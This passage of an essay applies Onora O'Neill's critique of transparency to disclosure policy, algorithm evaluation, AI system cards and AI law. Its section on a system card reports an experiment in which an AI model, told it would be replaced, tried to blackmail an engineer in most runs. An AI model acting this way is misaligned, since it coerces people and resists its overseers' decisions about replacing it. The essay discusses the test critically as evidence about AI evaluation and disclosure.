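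Disclosure has had modest results in field studies. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) tested letters telling patients about their doctors' ties to industry. The letters informed the patients, but the researchers concluded that disclosure could not be relied on to make patients allow for possible bias in their decisions. Experts may be no better at this. Maderer (2019) reported for Carnegie Mellon University that telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not affect their recommendations or their ratings of the research. The reviewers might have been careless, or they might have judged the methods directly and decided that the funding didn't matter.

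### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent. If that figure were right, it would be the best evidence that a simple disclosure can make people safer, and many officials treated it as such. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including Seattle and South Korea, adopted grades after the study appeared.

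Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the figure does not hold up. They had hoped to use hospital admissions as the main outcome in their own Seattle trial, but found that admissions varied too much for them to detect even a 20 per cent fall, and wondered why Los Angeles had been so different.

The original study rested on a double comparison, which Ho and colleagues write out roughly as follows:

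*effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive illnesses)*

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole state or all digestive illness in Los Angeles. It gives the right answer only if, without the grades, food-related illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same path as elsewhere. It would not have, because the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, but Ho and colleagues went back to 1983 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling.

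They then ran the original analysis on other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found nearly the same "effect". The original model also relied on the assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and compared the city with its neighbours, the benefit disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall was not significant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. The outbreak was in Southern California, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument.

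They did not re-examine the other two findings, so the grades may still have changed how restaurants behaved and where people ate. But higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because the scores depend on the inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) notes that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. O'Neill's complaint about league tables also applies to restaurant grades.

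*Digitizing Disclosure* reports a later experiment in which disclosure worked better. The researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp, which began to show restaurants' hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from restaurants scoring below a set threshold fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. Yelp then added a plain warning to the pages of restaurants below that threshold, and intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive another.

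This counts against the idea that published information just confuses people, and disclosure seems to have improved conduct as well. The result also supports O'Neill's point about intelligibility, because the warning added little information to the score, yet changed customers' behaviour further. Diners still could not assess the kitchen themselves, so their choices depended on the quality of the inspections.

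### Explanations of algorithms

Research on algorithms has also tended to measure how much people trust. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a database of published findings, contains 121 claims about how transparency affects trust, drawn from 116 records of papers. Much of this research concerns explainable AI, systems that give some account of how they reached an answer. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.194 between explanation and trust. Squaring that figure shows that explanation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

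The paper treats this finding as mildly good news, but on O'Neill's view it is not clearly good or bad, because an explanation that persuades people to accept a wrong answer raises the correlation just as much as one that persuades them to accept a right one. A better test would give people a system that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, with and without the explanation.

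More transparency does not always bring more trust. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes an experiment with a family healthcare robot that contradicts what a person remembers. The researchers varied how transparent and how sociable the robot was, and neither made a significant difference to any of five ratings of trust. One of those ratings was for transparency itself, and if people did not find the transparent robot more transparent, the experiment is weak evidence about how transparency affects trust. The *Atlas* also highlights a study by Ngo of fake-news detection and social recommendations, in which people's willingness to use a system rose with transparency up to a point and then fell.

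In *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) asked four doctoral students to rate how well 55 short descriptions of language software, written for the public, explained each system's task, workings and data. They also used language models to measure how plainly each description was written and how much of the full technical paper it conveyed. Plainer descriptions tended to explain the task better, but not the workings or the data. Descriptions that conveyed more of the paper tended to explain the workings better. This was a small pilot, but its results support O'Neill's distinction between how much a document discloses and how well a reader can follow it.

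### Which of her claims have been tested?

Researchers have most often tested O'Neill's claim that publishing more information does not by itself produce much trust. The claim has held up well, but it matters less than her other claims to her aim of well-placed trust.

Experiments have only partly tested her claim that openness makes people less truthful. Cain's advisers exaggerated more after disclosing an interest, but the audience for their advice stayed the same. None of these experiments compares public references, or anything like them, with confidential ones. The experiments on government do not show whether a flood of information confuses people, because each student read only a few web pages.

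There is less evidence on her alternative, and it is more mixed. The Yelp warnings support her demand for intelligible information. The games in which clients could catch and punish a liar support her demand that people be able to check what they are told, but the coin-jar experiments show that declaring an interest is not enough of a check. None of these experiments directly tests intelligent accountability. The nearest evidence is that information about public services has more effect when a third party sends it, which shows that people listen to intermediaries but not that they choose good ones.

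Researchers could test her main claim without much difficulty. They could give some patients the full published data on a good hospital and a bad one, give others a short account of both from independent judges, and see which group more often chose the good hospital.

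## What would her standard require of AI developers?

O'Neill has said little about AI, and most of what people now draw from her work on the subject is their own extension of it. In January 2018 she complained to the House of Lords that digital content can be "algorithmically distributed" with no sign of where it came from and no means of correction. In a later speech there, *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, O'Neill (2022) wanted technology companies and data brokers to lose the anonymity that protects them online. In January 2023 she was the main speaker on the opening panel of a University of Oxford workshop on AI and judgement. But her 2021 book leaves AI aside, and her speeches are mostly about data, elections and anonymous posts.

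O'Neill came closest to the subject in July 2019, in evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2019). A peer asked whether Parliament should monitor the algorithms behind search results and recommendations. She replied that people do not know which algorithms have chosen the material they see, and that one has to ask who benefits from their not knowing. She called the algorithms "key" but said that companies treat them as proprietary. Later in the session she called transparency an exceptionally weak form of discipline, for her usual reasons. She also criticised codes of ethics for online communication. She had been told that there were 70 or 80 of them, and complained that their authors issue them "without any attempt at justification or clarity about their implementation".

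O'Neill thinks little of transparency, but in the same answer in which she wanted to know about the algorithms, she made an exception for the financial audit of companies and the publication of their audited accounts. Anyone can read the accounts, and they are valuable because an auditor has already seen the books. Applied to AI, this suggests that someone outside the company, with access to the evidence, should check a developer's claims before the public has to rely on them.

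### Claims about a system and claims by it

O'Neill's account of trust is about people, who can be honest or dishonest, so it is not obvious how to apply it to a program. The statistician David Spiegelhalter found a practical way in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a 2018 lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He took from O'Neill the idea that organisations should demonstrate trustworthiness instead of trying to increase trust, and then separated claims about a system from claims by the system. He developed the lecture into an article, "Should We Trust Algorithms?", in 2020.

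A company's announcement that its program diagnoses ulcers accurately is a claim about the system, while the program's statement to a patient that she probably has an ulcer is a claim by the system. People make the company's claim and can be lying, so everything O'Neill says about honesty applies to them. Testers can check the program's claim for competence and reliability without deciding whether a program can be honest.

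To test the company's claims, Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of evaluation, modelled on drug trials.

| Phase | Drug | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests on people | Performance on a set of test cases |
| 2 | Estimates of the effect in selected patients | Comparison with human experts, and tests with users |
| 3 | Randomised trial against the existing treatment | Controlled trial of the effect in real use |
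| 4 | Watch for long-term side effects | Watch for problems in routine use |

Even a phase 1 result can mislead. Spiegelhalter tested several methods of predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, using a database of 1,309 passengers. A simple decision tree got 80.6 per cent of the test cases right and a neural network 79.4 per cent, so a league table would put the tree first. But when he ranked the methods again on thousands of random samples drawn from the test cases, the tree had only a 63 per cent probability of being the best. A developer who published the table without that figure would be telling the truth but giving readers too much confidence in the tree.

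For phase 2, he describes what happened when the company Babylon published studies of its diagnostic system in June 2018. Critics writing in the *Lancet* that November commended the company for doing the studies, but objected that it had used selected cases and no statistical testing, and that one doctor who performed poorly had influenced the comparison. This is a good argument for disclosure, since the critics could find these faults only because Babylon had published the studies.

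In his phase 3 example, researchers spent 29 months studying 40 junior doctors in an emergency department, randomly assigned to work with or without a computer program for diagnosing abdominal pain. Some of those without the program recorded their initial diagnosis on a form, and the rest had neither the program nor the form. The program was clumsy and only 64 per cent accurate. When it diagnosed appendicitis, it was wrong more than half the time, and it very rarely corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet admissions and surgery for patients with non-specific pain fell by more than 45 per cent, apparently because the forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. Nobody could have predicted this from the accuracy figures, and a program with excellent figures could presumably do harm just as unexpectedly.

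Much of what an AI developer can report when it releases a model belongs to phases 1 and 2. Spiegelhalter's standard would require the developer to say so, and to publish again once people had used the model for a while.

### Explanations in layers

Developers also need to explain the program's outputs. Spiegelhalter's example is Predict, a website for women who have had surgery for breast cancer and for their doctors. It estimates a patient's chance of survival for up to 15 years under different treatments. The site offers explanations at five levels: a gist in words, graphs and numbers that change as the user alters the details, text and tables on the methods, the mathematics, and the code. This is close to the "extendable information" that O'Neill recommended for consent. A patient can stop at the gist, and a statistician can check the equations and tell her whether the gist is fair.

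Publishing the code alone would not do this. One of the *Titanic* methods was a decision tree exactly as accurate as the simple one but larger, with a long string of questions about fares and ages. Anyone could read every branch, but few people could say what the branches meant as a whole.

A better explanation shows how the program reached its answer for this patient. GLADYS, an older program for stomach pain, added up points. Each patient started at −8, because about 30 per cent of patients had an ulcer. In Spiegelhalter's example, smoking, a family history of ulcers and other signs added 28 points, while a short history of pain and other signs against an ulcer took away 12. The total was 8, which meant a 68 per cent chance of an ulcer. A patient who had never smoked would see at once that the program had wrongly added points for smoking.

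Users can find larger faults as well. Spiegelhalter's team adapted a calculator that told people the age of their heart, and 2.9 million people used it in three days. It told nearly everyone that their heart was older than they were, and many were furious, partly because it ignored exercise. That complaint was reasonable. The calculator left exercise out because the doctors' database behind it had no record of fitness, and the team decided to add it. But in a trial with more than 3,000 people, those who learned their heart age had reduced their risk more after a year than those who saw an ordinary risk score. A survey of users' trust would not have revealed the problem with exercise or the reduction in risk.

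Large language models are much harder to explain than GLADYS because no one can list the points that produced an answer. Spiegelhalter also warns that explanations may confuse or mislead, so developers should test the explanations on users too.

### One system card, three readers

Developers make claims about a language model mainly in its system card. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to about 120 pages. It is old by the standards of the field, but it makes a good test because it contains plenty of bad news. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. The British and American governments' AI institutes also tested the model before release.

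In the card's most famous experiment, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails suggesting that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs it tried to blackmail the engineer, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

The card is accessible to a member of the public who knows that such documents exist, because she can download it free. She can follow the blackmail story, though probably not the pages of benchmark scores. But she can't assess how much the story matters, because Anthropic designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and blackmail in 84 per cent of those runs is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. She can assess something about the company's honesty, because it published an outside tester's unwelcome advice, and that is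 better evidence than any promise to be open.

An outside researcher can do more. She can run public benchmarks on the released model and compare her scores with Anthropic's, and she can use the code for similar blackmail experiments that Anthropic published a month later. But she cannot repeat Apollo's tests, because Anthropic never released the early version of the model. The card describes the training data only in general terms. It also reports a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The card doesn't include the plans, which Anthropic has an excellent reason to withhold, so she has to take the claim on trust.

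A regulator has staff who can understand the card and could assess it if they saw the evidence behind it. They will see that evidence only if the law requires the developer to share it or the developer chooses to. The two government institutes tested Opus 4 under voluntary agreements.

To meet O'Neill's tests, a developer would give the public a few pages on what the model might do to them and who had checked, with links to the detail, rather than a longer card. It would give researchers enough information about each method to repeat it where that is safe. Where it isn't safe, an independent reviewer would see the withheld evidence and say publicly whether it supports the claim. The outside testers would also report in their own words, including on anything they asked to see and weren't shown.

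### What the law requires

Two laws now set some of the requirements for AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers that train the largest models and have revenues above $500 million. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

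| Law | What the developer publishes | What goes to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used to train the model | Technical documentation on request and, for models that pose "systemic risk", reports of serious incidents |

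California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A developer may black out trade secrets or anything that would endanger public safety, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. It also has to keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. O'Neill would probably value that clause more than the reports, because it is aimed at deception.

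The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The European Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate the model itself, so it can act as the independent judge that intelligent accountability requires. The Act does less to ensure that the public learns what the Commission concludes, because most of the information the Commission receives is confidential. If it reviews a developer's documents and finds nothing wrong, the public may never learn that the review took place.

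### The case for more disclosure

Campaigners for more disclosure can reply that O'Neill's worry is premature, since developers still withhold so much. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 items of information. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also made the questions harder. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

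The index mainly measures disclosure. A developer earns a point by giving the information, whether or not an ordinary reader could find it, understand it or tell if it was true. Earlier editions also gave credit for evaluations that outsiders could reproduce, which is closer to assessability, but only for experts. Scores such as IBM's 95 and xAI's 14 therefore show how much each company disclosed about its models, not whether its claims are true.

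Still, the campaigners are right that a low score is a problem by O'Neill's standard too. Readers can't assess a claim if the evidence for it is withheld, however clear the summary is. The campaigners are also right that a document can be useful without the public reading it. Most people who heard about the blackmail experiment heard from journalists who had read the card. O'Neill would ask whether those journalists reported the conditions of the experiment along with the 84 per cent figure.

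Experts do not always need information to be published, though. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm many American health systems used to pick out patients for extra care underestimated the needs of black patients. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The researchers found this by studying one hospital's records, which the hospital was unlikely to publish. Giving a few experts access to those records did more than a public report would have.

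### Showing that a decision is correct

Some philosophers argued in 2026 that people who ask for transparent algorithms are asking for the wrong thing. Unlike O'Neill, they use "transparency" to mean a view of an algorithm's inner workings, whoever gets to see them. They think users need a justification, which shows why a decision is correct, and that how the algorithm reached the decision is usually irrelevant. They imagine a system in which one model makes a recommendation and another, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes the argument for it. The argument need not describe what the first model did.

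Their main example is a man with late-stage cancer. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years, but the AI recommends palliative care. A merely transparent system would reveal that the man's ethnic group had counted towards the recommendation, and he and his doctor might well reject it as prejudice. But his ethnicity was a proxy for how much he values sharing food, which is central to his culture. He sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it, and chemotherapy would leave him with nausea and mouth ulcers. A justification would have pointed all of this out to the doctor, who had it in her notes but overlooked it.

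The example is persuasive and suits O'Neill's tests well. The patient can understand an argument about food and is the best judge of whether it is true of him, but he could do nothing with a list of the variables a model had used.

But a system that can argue for any recommendation will also argue for the bad ones. The philosophers answer that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false statement or a bad inference, which an expert reader has a chance of catching. They add that justification is no substitute for reliability. They are right, but the chance may be small when the doctor is busy and the argument is fluent. Nobody should assume that these arguments help her catch more mistakes than they lead her to accept until someone has counted both.

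They also raise a harder case. Sam, who is black, applies for a loan with a credit score of 680. The bank's system rejects him and explains that his score is below 720, which is a reasonable threshold. But the system rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660, and gives them an equally reasonable explanation. Because each justification is acceptable on its own, the philosophers want auditors to compare justifications across many applicants, and to have access to the training data and the records of how the bank tested the system. So they too need a good deal of disclosure, whether in O'Neill's sense or only to auditors. They reject only the idea that looking inside the algorithm would settle the matter.

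They are probably right, because a model can treat people differently by race without an explicit rule to do so. But Sam has only his own letter, and nothing in it would make him suspicious. He depends on the auditors, and on the bank being honest about whether the letter gives the real reason for its decision. If the bank knows the argument was written after the decision but lets him believe it is why he was refused, it is deceiving him by O'Neill's definition, even if the argument is good.
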